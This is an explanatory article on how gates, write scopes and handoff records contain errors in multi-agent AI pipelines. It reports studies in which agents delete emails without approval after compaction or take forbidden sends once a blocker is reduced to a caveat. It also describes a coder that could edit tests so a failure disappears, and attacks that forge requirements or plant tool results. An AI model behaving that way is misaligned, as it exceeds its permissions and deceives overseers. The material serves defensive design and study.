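# How gates at handoffs and limits on write access contain errors in multi-agent AI pipelines

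## Agents, artefacts and how an error travels down a pipeline

A multi-agent AI pipeline divides one job among several agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and has a role and a task. Each agent works on what an earlier agent produced and produces something for the next. Artefacts are the durable things that agents produce or change, such as specifications, source files, tests, datasets and reports. A handoff passes an artefact from one agent to another, with some record of how it was made. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns tasks, starts the agents and moves work between them.

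Later artefacts build on earlier ones, so a mistake in an early artefact can spread to all that follow. Engineers limit this spread with gates and write scopes. A gate is a check that blocks a handoff until a stated condition is met. *SPOQ* (2026), a system in which many agents write software together, has two gates. One scores the plan before coding starts, and the other scores the code afterwards. Each uses ten metrics scored from 0 to 100, and the aggregate must reach 95% to pass. A write scope is the set of artefacts that an agent may create, change or delete during a task.

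### A wrong unit in a specification

Suppose a customer runs a web service and wants to limit each user to 100 requests per minute. Four agents share the job. A planner reads the customer's request and writes a specification. A coder reads the specification and writes source files. A tester writes and runs tests. A reviewer reads the specification, the code and the test results and writes a verdict. The planner mistakenly writes "100 requests per second" in the specification.

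The coder builds a counter that resets every second and refuses the 101st call, which implements the specification correctly. The tester works from the same specification and checks that 100 calls within a second succeed, that the next one fails, and that a call in the following second succeeds. All the tests pass. The reviewer goes through the specification clause by clause, finds code and a passing test for each, and approves the release. Every user can now send 6,000 requests a minute, sixty times what the customer wanted.

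The coder, the tester and the reviewer all did their own jobs properly. Each compared something with the specification and found no mismatch. Comparing the specification with the customer's request would have exposed the error, but only the planner ever had the request. By the end, four artefacts agreed fully, which made the work look better supported, although all four depended on the same wrong word. Changing that word would have fixed the error at the first handoff, but fixing it at the end requires a new specification, new code, new tests and another review.

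A gate between planner and coder could have stopped the error if it compared the specification with the request. A gate that checked only whether the specification was clear and measurable would have let the error through, because "100 per second" is as measurable as "100 per minute". Several of *SPOQ*'s planning metrics similarly assess the clarity of the goal or the quality of the success criteria.

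A write scope would not have helped here, since writing the specification is the planner's job. It would help if the planner had been right and the coder had confused the units, causing the tester's test to fail. A coder that may edit the tests could make the failure disappear by changing the test, but one that may write only source files has to leave the failing test in place, where the reviewer will find it. The limit on writing keeps the artefacts separate enough for a gate to compare them.

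*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a case close to the invented example, in which agents built a small command-line game from a written goal. The code passed 43 tests, but a check against the original goal found three statements that it did not satisfy. The gaps were in the contracts (the component specifications the coding agent worked from), and the code became correct once the contracts were corrected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that ended in false confidence on one question because the later stages committed to a firm probability without checking that the evidence from upstream had any substance. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

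Many errors start later in the pipeline. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent wrote a specification of an existing program's behaviour and another rebuilt the program from it. Some failures came from the specification. For example, it might record that invalid input produces an error but omit the exit code, and the second agent would choose 1 where the test expected 2. The largest group of failures, 52%, came from the implementation. Comparing the implementation with the specification can in principle find these errors, but whether it does in practice depends on the tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) revised a set of specifications until they accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures in agent-written tests. The tests became more valid, but their mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that they detect, stayed low.

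### Where the two controls come from

Both controls are much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, which is also the reason to give an agent a write scope. They also argued that a lock that needs two keys to open is safer than a lock that needs one. Accountants have a similar rule, separation of duties: the clerk who enters a payment may not also approve it. Gates come from that rule and from staged review in engineering, where a design must pass inspection before anyone builds from it.

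Two early language-model pipelines, ChatDev and MetaGPT (both 2023), imitated a software company, with agents as manager, programmer and tester. ChatDev's agents worked mainly through conversation, while MetaGPT's passed one another structured documents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions in several such systems and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chain workflows, including MetaGPT, the share of agents that had adopted the error rose in steps as it moved from one stage to the next. An agent probably gives more weight to its own instructions than to another agent's document, so the experiment is better evidence of the route an error takes than of how often an ordinary error reaches later stages.

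### The arithmetic of compounding

If a pipeline has five stages, each of which is right 95% of the time, and an error at any stage spoils the result, the chance of a sound result is 0.95^5, about 77%. If a gate after every stage stops 75% of defective artefacts, and the agents repair everything it stops, the chance that an error arises and gets through falls from 0.05 to 0.0125 per stage. The chance of a sound result then rises to 0.9875^5, about 94%. For n stages with error rate p and gates with detection rate d, the chance of a sound result is (1 − p(1 − d))^n. To reach 99% over the same five stages, the gates would have to stop about 96% of errors.

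*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states a related bound for agents that work on separate subtasks and send their results to one combiner. Without checks, a system of n agents fails at most n times as often as a single agent, and a central hub that detects errors lowers this bound. The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent and the hub's detection rate is about the same for every subtask.

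The calculation for the pipeline needs the same two assumptions, and real pipelines break both. Their agents read the same specification and often run on the same underlying model. If the same difficult jobs cause errors at every stage, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, and more than 77% of ungated runs come out sound. At the extreme, if all five stages fail on the same 5% of jobs, 95% of runs are sound. But a gate that uses the same model and specification will tend to pass the agents' errors. Assuming independence therefore overstates both how often the ungated pipeline fails and how well the gates catch errors.

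In the rate-limit example, suppose the gates stop three quarters of the errors in the four later stages but none in the specification, because every check uses the specification as its standard. The chance of a sound result is then 0.95 × 0.9875^4, or about 90%. Failures rise from 6% of runs to nearly 10%, and about half of the failing runs now contain a wrong specification.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both shared errors, given to all agents through a common input, and separate errors, given to one agent alone. They compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the error. They could predict which set-ups were most susceptible from measurements of how single agents respond to errors, with a mean rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a direct regression. They also used these estimates to choose which agent to give retrieved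 evidence. These runs used 16% more tokens than runs without retrieval, and accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on average because the evidence added information that the chain did not already contain.

### Why more reviewers do not solve it

In the example, adding two more reviewers and taking a vote would not catch the error, because all three would read "100 per second" in the specification and approve. If the planner gets the specification wrong in 5% of jobs and no reviewer sees anything else, the pipeline fails in at least 5% of jobs, however many reviewers it has. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that copies of the final agent cannot mask an error that they all receive from the same upstream stage.

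They tested voting on a pipeline for chemical safety. One agent finds a substance's page at the European Chemicals Agency, another renders the page as images, and a third reads the hazard codes. They ran the third agent on three models and kept each code that a majority reported. The outcomes for substances with several hazard statements were as follows.

| Configuration | Failed runs |
|---|---|
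| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote of the three | 1 of 70 |

The vote hid nearly all the weaker models' mistakes but did no better than the best model alone. The study covered only nine substances, so the difference between 0 and 1 means little. More important for pipelines, all three models worked from saved copies of the correct pages. If the capture agent had rendered the wrong page, all three would have read the wrong hazards from it.

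Tunctürk and colleagues also treat the voting rule as a component that can fail. If the rule fails with probability v, and the agents' errors make the vote wrong with probability f when it works, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)f. Adding agents cannot reduce this below v. On their estimates, a voting rule that failed 5% of the time would largely cancel the vote's advantage over even the middle model. Using different base models helps only to a degree, because they usually share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data.

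### What ungated systems do in measurements

The most quoted figures on this subject come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the "independent" design, three agents work in parallel and a program concatenates their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralised" design, an orchestrator cross-checks the agents' work before combining it. Error amplification was 17.2 in the independent design and 4.4 in the centralised design, compared with 1 for a single agent.

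Kim and colleagues define the 17-fold figure for independent agents as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents, and they estimate it from the tokens in the execution traces. It cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as many tasks, because the single agents failed 53.4% of theirs and no design could fail even twice as often. For the ratio of failed tasks, they give about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows that ratio, calculated from their mean success rates.

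| Design | Trace-level amplification | Mean success | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised (agents debate) | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The independent design is also not a pipeline, since its agents never build on one another's work. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to all their results, amplification had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for other features of coordination (p = 0.658). More usefully for gates, the designs with some form of cross-checking cut factual errors by 22.7% on average, while independent agents increased them by 4.6%. Even so, the centralised systems completed no more tasks than a single agent did. On PlanCraft, a crafting task whose steps depend strictly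 on one another, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The study supports checking agents' work, but it gives little reason to split a sequential job among several agents.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes from a close reading of 150 traces, then assembled more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. The failure modes fall into three groups. System design issues include disobeying the task specification, misalignment between agents includes continuing without asking for clarification, and verification failures include stopping too early and approving wrong output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to three places where a check can sit: the specifications that agents receive, the handoffs between them, and the criteria for calling the joint work complete.

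The taxonomy is more reliable as a list of failure modes than as a measure of how often they occur. *Maat* (2026), which maps its own checks onto the failure modes, omits their frequencies because they changed between revisions of the taxonomy. The taxonomy is also based on systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that when each agent keeps its own private context, some of the modes cannot arise and others get worse, including the distortion of a task's scope when one agent delegates it to another.

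Of the 14 failure modes, incorrect verification seems to separate failed runs from successful ones most sharply. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and, with Gemini-3-Flash, found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since an agent that approves a wrong result has verified it incorrectly. The definition does not explain why half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a faulty check.

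Errors accumulate over the life of a project as well as within a single run. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) had agents develop software through successive milestones and traced each failing test to its origin. Faults that had spread from earlier work made up a growing share of the failures in later stages. A language model classified the causes and attributed about 57% of the events in these chains of errors to buggy logic, rather than missing or unnecessary code.

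An error does not always reach the end of a pipeline, because a later agent may correct it. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish three outcomes when one agent receives another's answer: it may pass on a mistake, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The compounding formula covers only the first. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that agents corrected a good deal. They ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields and scored the unsupported claims in each answer. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, though factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Every agent in those chains received the original prompt along with the earlier answers, which may account for part of the improvement.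 In the rate-limit example, the coder, tester and reviewer receive only the planner's interpretation of the original prompt.

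## What a handoff must carry

The coder in the rate-limit example could have caught the wrong unit if the handoff had included the customer's own sentence. A handoff therefore needs to include the requirements in their original wording as well as the work. It also needs to include open questions and the evidence behind each claim, so that the next agent can tell a measurement from a guess. Finally, it needs to list any blockers, which are unmet conditions that must be met before an agent may take a given action. For example, an agent may have to wait for security approval before sending a file outside the company.

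According to UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides on dividing work among agents, summaries lose source links, qualifiers and open questions first, and a summary of a summary keeps only the conclusion. The slides recommend passing a file path instead, so that every agent reads the original. But they recommend giving a reviewer the changed code without the builder's account of it, which would steer the reviewer towards agreement. The slides report no experiment on summaries, but several studies from 2026 measured this kind of loss.

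### Facts survive while restrictions disappear

For *Facts Without Rules* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. Each conversation contains facts that the next agent needs, such as the time of a meeting, and restrictions on sensitive details, such as "do not include in the final report". A judge model scored how well each item survived in the summary: 1 if preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. When the summary was limited to 25 words, nearly all the facts survived, but many restrictions did not.

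| Model | Restrictions, baseline | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

Between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely, depending on the model, while none of the facts did. Relabelling the restrictions as instructions moved the score by at most about 0.07 in either direction, which counts against the plausible explanation that models treat restrictions as background. GPT-5-mini's score for restrictions also fell by 0.381 between the first and third handoffs when each agent recalled only part of the previous record. The fall was small and statistically uncertain when each agent received the full record.

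A single agent can lose restrictions in the same way. When a long session nears the model's context limit, many systems replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. The summary had also dropped it in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing, so counting only wrongful deletions would have missed most of the cases where the instruction was lost.

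In a wider set of tests, the compaction methods kept 17% of such standing instructions on average. Retention rose above 90% when a small model read every user message and copied the instructions into a separate list, which the system attached to the summary.

How much disappears also depends on the model. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, studied financial compliance tasks split among agents. Policy facts weakened by 56–85% with a 32-billion-parameter model, but by only 3–6% with gpt-4.1-mini. But a stronger model does not solve the problem under a tight length limit. The flagship model in *Facts Without Rules* scored only 0.526 for restrictions under a 25-word limit.

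### When a requirement becomes a caveat

A restriction can also survive a handoff in wording so vague that it indicates a detail is sensitive but does little to prevent disclosure. In *Facts Without Rules*, GPT-5-mini disclosed a sensitive detail in 44 of 48 runs when the handoff contained no restriction, and in 35 when it contained the words "use discretion". The number fell to 6 with "please consider not disclosing" and to 2 with an explicit prohibition.

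*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this change happens between agents. In one case, the task is to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewing agent flags the gap. The handoff still mentions the approval, but as a formality to complete later instead of a condition for sending. The executing agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

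They describe a blocker by four fields:

- **Stop status:** the action must not go ahead.
- **Prerequisite:** what is missing, here the security approval.
- **Responsible authority:** who can supply it.
- **Fallback:** what an agent may do in the meantime, here request the approval.

In each run, a reviewer with access to the full policy first identified the blocker. A separate model call then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, such as a request to compress it or to fit it into an existing plan. Finally, an executor that saw the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, chose from a fixed list of actions.

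The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in every episode, so any loss came after detection. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff omitted it, deferred it, reduced it to a caveat or left out the details needed to act on it. They counted forbidden actions separately.

| What happened to the blocker in the handoff | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
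|---|---|---|
| Copied directly (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed in a format that preserves its fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Set beside a precedent or an old exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Placed after an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for someone downstream to settle (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several steps (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |

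Multihop compression deactivated more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. Deactivation describes only the handoff text, while the forbidden-action rate also depends on what the executor does with that text. Compression mostly removes information, and it lost the stop status in 86.1% of handoffs but the fallback in only 54.2%, so nearly half the executors could still read about a safe alternative. Ownership deferral changes what the information means. In one example, a memory note came to look like authorisation and the duty to obtain approval passed to the executor with no named owner, which gives the executor a reason to proceed.

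Another result from Sun and colleagues fits this explanation, though they did not test it directly. When they added only the fallback to damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to 10.9%.

These rates do not measure how often ordinary pipelines lose blockers. The tasks are synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, and most conditions deliberately put pressure on the blocker. The executor also had instructions to trust the handoff and treat caveats as non-blocking, which made a forbidden action likely once a blocker had become a caveat.

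Across all conditions, deactivation also varied widely by model, from 16.2% with Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% with DS-V4-Pro in non-thinking mode. GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden action, although 22.7% of its handoffs had deactivated the blocker. The experiment shows that correct detection upstream is not enough, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice.

### Repairing the record or only the action

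Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on 64 handoffs, nearly all with a deactivated blocker. One put the missing fields back into the handoff. The other left the handoff unchanged and told the executor to check for authorisation. Each handoff went through two executor routes, which gave 128 runs per row.

| Remedy | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6.2% | 85.2% |
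| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all but the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| Restore all but the authority | 92.2% | 0% |
| Restore all but the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |
| Leave the handoff damaged, ask for an authorisation check | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The stop status had the most effect on the immediate action. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only a stop status, such as "do not send", cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite, such as "approval is missing", left them at 73.4%. Without the prerequisite and the authority, however, no agent can later tell when the restriction ends or who may lift it.

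The 7.0% figure probably understates the risk of a missing stop status. The repair that left out the stop status still added a statement of the forbidden action, restored the fallback, and changed the handoff's recommended action to match, so the executor had other reasons to stop.

The authorisation check prevented forbidden actions almost as well as a full repair, but it affects only one decision. The executor looks for permission, finds none and stops, while the handoff still describes the approval as a formality. In the experiment, 95.3% of the handoffs remained deactivated even though the check had nearly eliminated forbidden actions. If a planning agent later reads the same file, or the pipeline stores it as memory, the error is still there, and the next agent may have no check of its own. A test that examines only final actions would show almost no problem. A pipeline that reuses its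 handoffs therefore needs to compare each one with the blockers recorded upstream, even if it also checks permission before every risky action.

### What a signature proves

Ordinary software can also carry the requirements and check the result. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic business requests. Each request has three settings and two mandatory rules, such as one that a vendor must not have network access if a security review is switched on.

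The check works in these steps:

1. An orchestrator reads the request. For each requirement, it copies the original sentence and translates it into a condition that code can evaluate.
2. Software discards any item whose quotation does not occur in the request, then signs the list.
3. Two worker agents receive the list and propose settings, and a merging agent combines them into a decision.
4. Software checks the signature when the list arrives and later tests the decision against every condition.
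5. If the decision violates a condition, the merging agent gets one chance to repair it. If the violation remains, the system does not act.

The main experiment compared signed lists with free-text summaries, structured JSON and several other designs in 1,440 runs with Qwen3-8B. Some runs had no attacker, and some passed the handoff through a relay that shortened it. In others, an attacker rewrote a requirement in transit, planted a false tool result or told the merging agent that a requirement was advisory. Across the three attacks, the system committed to a decision that broke a requirement in 69.4% of runs with structured JSON and 9.0% of runs with signed lists.

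Most of that gain came from the signed-list system refusing to decide. Without an attacker, violations fell from 56.2% to 14.6%, but the share of correct decisions stayed at 43.8%, and the system declined to decide in 39.6% of runs. On the same wrong decisions, the software check caught 78.7% and a language-model checker caught 59.0%.

The signature itself mattered when an attacker rewrote the requirement in transit. Unsigned lists then led to violations in 79.2% of runs because the software enforced the forged requirement, while signed lists led to none because the software rejected every altered list on arrival.

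With two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, structured JSON rarely led to violations when there was no attacker (2.8% and 8.3%). Signed lists did slightly worse (11.1% and 16.7%), partly because the software enforced conditions that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. For models that already follow requirements well, the main benefit of signed lists is protection against tampering.

Software computes a signature from the exact bytes of the list and a secret key, so a receiver can confirm that someone with the key signed those bytes and that nobody has changed them since. The calculation doesn't use the customer's request, so a signature cannot show that the list is faithful to the request. Suppose the planner in the rate-limit example quoted "100 requests per minute" but translated it into a condition of at most 100 per second. The quotation would match the request and the signature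 would be valid, but the software would enforce the wrong limit.

The experiments show the same weakness. Without an attacker, Qwen3-8B's lists contained 85.1% of the true requirements, and only 70.4% of the listed items were correct. The most common error was recording a preference as an obligation. Violations fell to zero when Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list instead. Adding one malicious line to the request before the orchestrator read it raised violations with signed lists to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In each of these cases, the list was already wrong when the software signed it.

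Another check before signing looked for faults such as sentences in the request that stated a requirement no listed item covered. It blocked all the violations from the malicious line but also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests. Part of its word list came from the attack texts, so it would probably do worse against an attacker who used different words.

### Typed fields and free text

A typed schema gives each kind of information its own named field, but the evidence that this protects requirements is weak. With Qwen3-8B and no attacker, Chen and colleagues found violations in 56.2% of runs using structured JSON and 62.5% of runs using free text. They also cite a result from *Facts Without Rules* in which a typed schema did not reliably beat free text. In both formats, a language model writes the content and can omit a restriction from a field as easily as from a paragraph.

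Typed fields help when their contents are correct. Wang, Goyal and colleagues used the known correct answers to attach a list of permitted audiences to each fact. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B then disclosed nothing to the wrong audience in 48 runs each. When the researchers kept the format but reversed the permissions, disclosures rose to 44 and 38, respectively. With 5% of the labels wrong, there were 2 or 3 disclosures in 48 runs, and with 30% wrong there were 11 to 15.

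The compression results from Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion. With a format that preserved the blocker's fields, 27.8% of blockers were still deactivated, down from 97.2%. A designer should therefore reserve fields for restrictions, copy the restrictions into them verbatim where possible, and compare the result with the source.

### Handoff contracts

A handoff contract specifies what the sender must provide and what the receiver may do with it. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts the idea from Bertrand Meyer's Design by Contract, a method of stating the conditions that must hold before and after a piece of software runs. Under Song's rules, each handoff separates verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence. It also names one owner for every change, and software outside the agents sets the permissions that come with the task.

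One rule is that a downstream agent may not state an upstream hypothesis as fact without independent evidence. Suppose one agent writes that slow database queries probably caused an outage. A second agent repeats this as the cause, and a third starts to rebuild the database. Two documents now give the same diagnosis, but nobody has tested it. Under the rule, the second agent must either find its own evidence, such as a query log, or pass the claim on as a hypothesis. The forecasting pipeline described earlier failed in much the same way.

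Song also distinguishes a search that succeeds but finds nothing from a search that fails. If a database times out, the next agent must not conclude that a warehouse has no capacity. Each piece of required evidence therefore carries a status: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If a required item is unresolved, the agent must withhold its conclusion or refer the decision to a person, and it must name the missing item.

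UT Austin gives a shorter contract for delegating a task, which covers the objective, the expected output, the permitted tools and the boundaries, including a time limit. The worker returns a receipt with its claim, the supporting evidence, the commands it ran, the open questions and the path of the finished file. If a receipt has no evidence, a program can reject it before the pipeline makes another model call. A partial result is acceptable if the receipt lists exactly what remains to be done.

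Neither source tests its contract in a controlled experiment. Song acknowledges offering only a test suite and a constructed example. The measurements of lost restrictions and blockers support including many of the same fields, but they do not show that a complete contract makes a pipeline more reliable. A program can confirm that a claim cites a source, but checking whether the source supports the claim requires a gate that tests content.

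### An example of a good record

Suppose the coder in the rate-limit example has finished and hands the work to an agent that releases software. The customer has also asked for the limit to stay off until the support manager approves a notice to users. The handoff record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements, quoted | "Limit each user to 100 requests per minute." "Keep the limit off until our support manager approves the notice to users." Source: `request.md` |
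| Artefacts | `src/limiter.py` and `tests/test_limiter.py`, version 12 |
| Verified fact | The service refuses a user's 101st request within a minute. Evidence: `results/run-12.txt` |
| Hypothesis | The count stays accurate when several servers share the traffic. No test covers this yet. |
| Missing evidence | Peak traffic is unknown because the lookup timed out. |
| Open question | Does the limit apply to the customer's own staff? |
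| Blocker: stop status | Do not switch the limit on. |
| Blocker: prerequisite | Approval of the notice to users |
| Blocker: authority | The customer's support manager |
| Blocker: fallback | Install the code with the limit off and request approval. |

With this record, the release agent can install the code but has no grounds to switch the limit on or to report that it works across several servers. When the support manager approves the notice, the release agent adds the approval and its source to the record and changes the stop status. It leaves the rest of the blocker in the record so a later agent can see why the release waited and who allowed it to proceed.

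## What an automated gate checks, and how well

An automated gate tests an artefact and its handoff record against a stated condition and returns a verdict that the orchestrator must follow. *TAG* (Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete example from Microsoft, where agents write detection rules for the security product Sentinel. Each rule starts as a sentence describing activity on a customer's systems. One agent turns the sentence into a database query. Another labels the query with entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and a third records which columns of the result hold accounts, addresses and other entities.

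Each of these agents works in the same loop:

1. The agent explores the data with its tools and submits an artefact.
2. Software runs a list of tests in a fixed order, with the cheap ones first. A query faces at least 12 programmed tests and then two or three judgements by a separate model.
3. The first failure ends the round, and the agent receives an error message. A useful message gives the missing column's name and lists the columns that exist.
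4. The agent revises the artefact and submits it again.
5. The loop ends when every test passes, when the agent reaches ten consecutive failures or 60 model calls, or when it declares the task impossible.

### After a rejection

A retry helps if the agent has the information to correct the fault. Suppose that, in the rate-limit example, a gate after the coder compares the code with the customer's request. The gate rejects the code, but the limit in the specification is still "per second", so every retry either fails again or departs from the specification. The orchestrator has to return the job to the planner, and it can do so only if the gate's message identifies the faulty artefact as well as the failed test.

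Conflicting conditions can also use up the retries. In Sentinel, a query that returned no results failed one test. The agent widened the filter, and a model judge then rejected the query because it no longer matched the description. Melamed and colleagues found that this back-and-forth was the most common failure at the query stage. A limit on retries at least ends the loop. *SPOQ* set a limit of three after one agent kept retrying while installing dependencies.

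Stopping work on one item does little harm when the pipeline has others to process. Of 931 descriptions that entered the Sentinel pipeline, 331 became finished rules, and the query stage alone discarded 52.5%. Melamed and colleagues accept such losses because a bad rule would reach every customer, while an agent can regenerate a good rule that the gate rejected. A pipeline with one customer and one job has no other work to continue with, so a job stopped at a gate has to go back to an earlier stage or to a person.

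### Four kinds of condition

Gates differ most in what they compare the artefact with. The last column of the table below shows how each kind of gate handles the wrong unit in the rate-limit example.

| Condition | What it can detect | What it misses | Rate-limit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Missing fields, invalid syntax, references to things that do not exist | Wrong content in the right form | Passes, because the limit has a number and a unit |
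| Executable test | Behaviour that differs from what the test expects | Behaviour that no test exercises, and any error in the test's own source | Passes, because the tests also expect 100 per second |
| Comparison with a source | Omissions and changes between the source and the artefact | Errors in the source, and anything it leaves open | Fails, because the request says "minute" |
| Review by another model | Faults of meaning that are hard to state as a program | Faults outside the material it receives, and some within it | Depends on whether the reviewer has the request |

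When a requirement is a number or a quotation, software can compare it with the source. Otherwise a model has to make the comparison, as in Sentinel, where a judge model assesses whether a query captures the intended behaviour. Software is preferable when both are possible, because it takes little compute and gives the same result each time. In the experiment on signed lists, it also caught more of the wrong decisions than a model did.

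A gate with several conditions also needs a rule for combining them. *SPOQ* requires an average of 95 across ten scores and a minimum for each score, which is 90 for a plan and 80 for code. One of the code scores is the percentage of tests that pass, so a change that fails a fifth of its tests can still pass the gate if its other nine scores average about 97. An average is reasonable for qualities that vary by degree, such as readability, but it lets a good readability score make up for a broken function. A requirement that must hold should be a separate condition that no other score can offset.

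### How much defective work still passes

A gate's detection rate does not by itself give the quality of what comes out. That also depends on how much defective work went in and how much sound work the gate refused. If p is the share of artefacts that are defective, d the detection rate and f the false-rejection rate, the share of passed work that is still defective is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

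If 100 artefacts reach a gate and 20% are defective (p = 0.2), a gate that catches 75% of defective artefacts (d = 0.75) stops 15 and passes 5. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of sound artefacts (f = 0.05), it refuses 4 of the 80 and passes 76. The next agent receives 81 artefacts, of which 5, or about 6%, are defective. The escape rate is the share of defective artefacts that pass the gate, which is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

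| p | d | f | Passed work that is defective | Rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 6.2% | 21% |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.6% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.7% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 20.8% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 77% |

With the same gate, either 0.5% or 21% of the work that passes is defective, depending on how good the agent feeding it is. When that agent is good, most rejections are false, so the pipeline uses most of its retries on sound work. Raising the false-rejection rate from 5% to 25% barely changes the quality of what passes, but the gate sends back five times as many sound artefacts.

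The formula describes a single attempt. If a gate's verdict on the same artefact varies, retries can let through a defect that it rejected earlier. Suppose a model reviewer has a 75% chance of catching a certain defect each time it reads the artefact, and the agent keeps resubmitting without fixing it. If the readings are independent, the defect gets through within three attempts 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³) and within ten attempts 94% of the time. Readings by one model are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. An orchestrator can avoid part of the problem by refusing any resubmission that leaves the rejected passage unchanged.

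### Experiments that remove the gate

The usual way to measure a gate's effect is an ablation, which runs the same pipeline with and without the gate. *SPOQ* includes an ablation that used Claude models on four software projects, among them an online shop and a chat service, with four runs per project.

| Measure | No gates | Code gate only | Plan and code gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per task | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
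| Tests passed | 91.25% | 95.0% | 99.75% |
| Rework cycles | 3.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

Rework fell as checking increased, which supports the argument that a fault takes less work to fix in a plan than in code. But the version with both gates also scheduled its tasks differently, so the last column does not isolate the effect of the planning gate. The measures are also hard to interpret. *SPOQ* treats a rise in security issues found, from 1.75 to 4.75, as a sign of better detection, but in a separate experiment on human review it treats a fall from 2.50 to 1.25 as a sign of better security. The fully automatic version there left 0.47 defects per task, more than the ungated version left in the ablation on the same four projects. These problems weaken the evidence for the size of the result more than the evidence for its direction.

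Repeating the experiment with a second model family, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave the same order. Overall quality scores were 58 out of 100 with no gates, 70 with the code gate and 83 with both. Each project had only one run, and the scale differed from the first experiment's, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable. The Qwen agents wrote tests only when both gates were in place, and then for only three of the four projects.

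Melamed and colleagues tested their gates on 50 rules, only at the ATT&CK labelling stage. They scored every final label with the full set of five tests, regardless of which tests had been active while the agent worked.

| Version | Labels that passed all five tests |
|---|---|
| Complete | 80% |
| No model judges | 68% |
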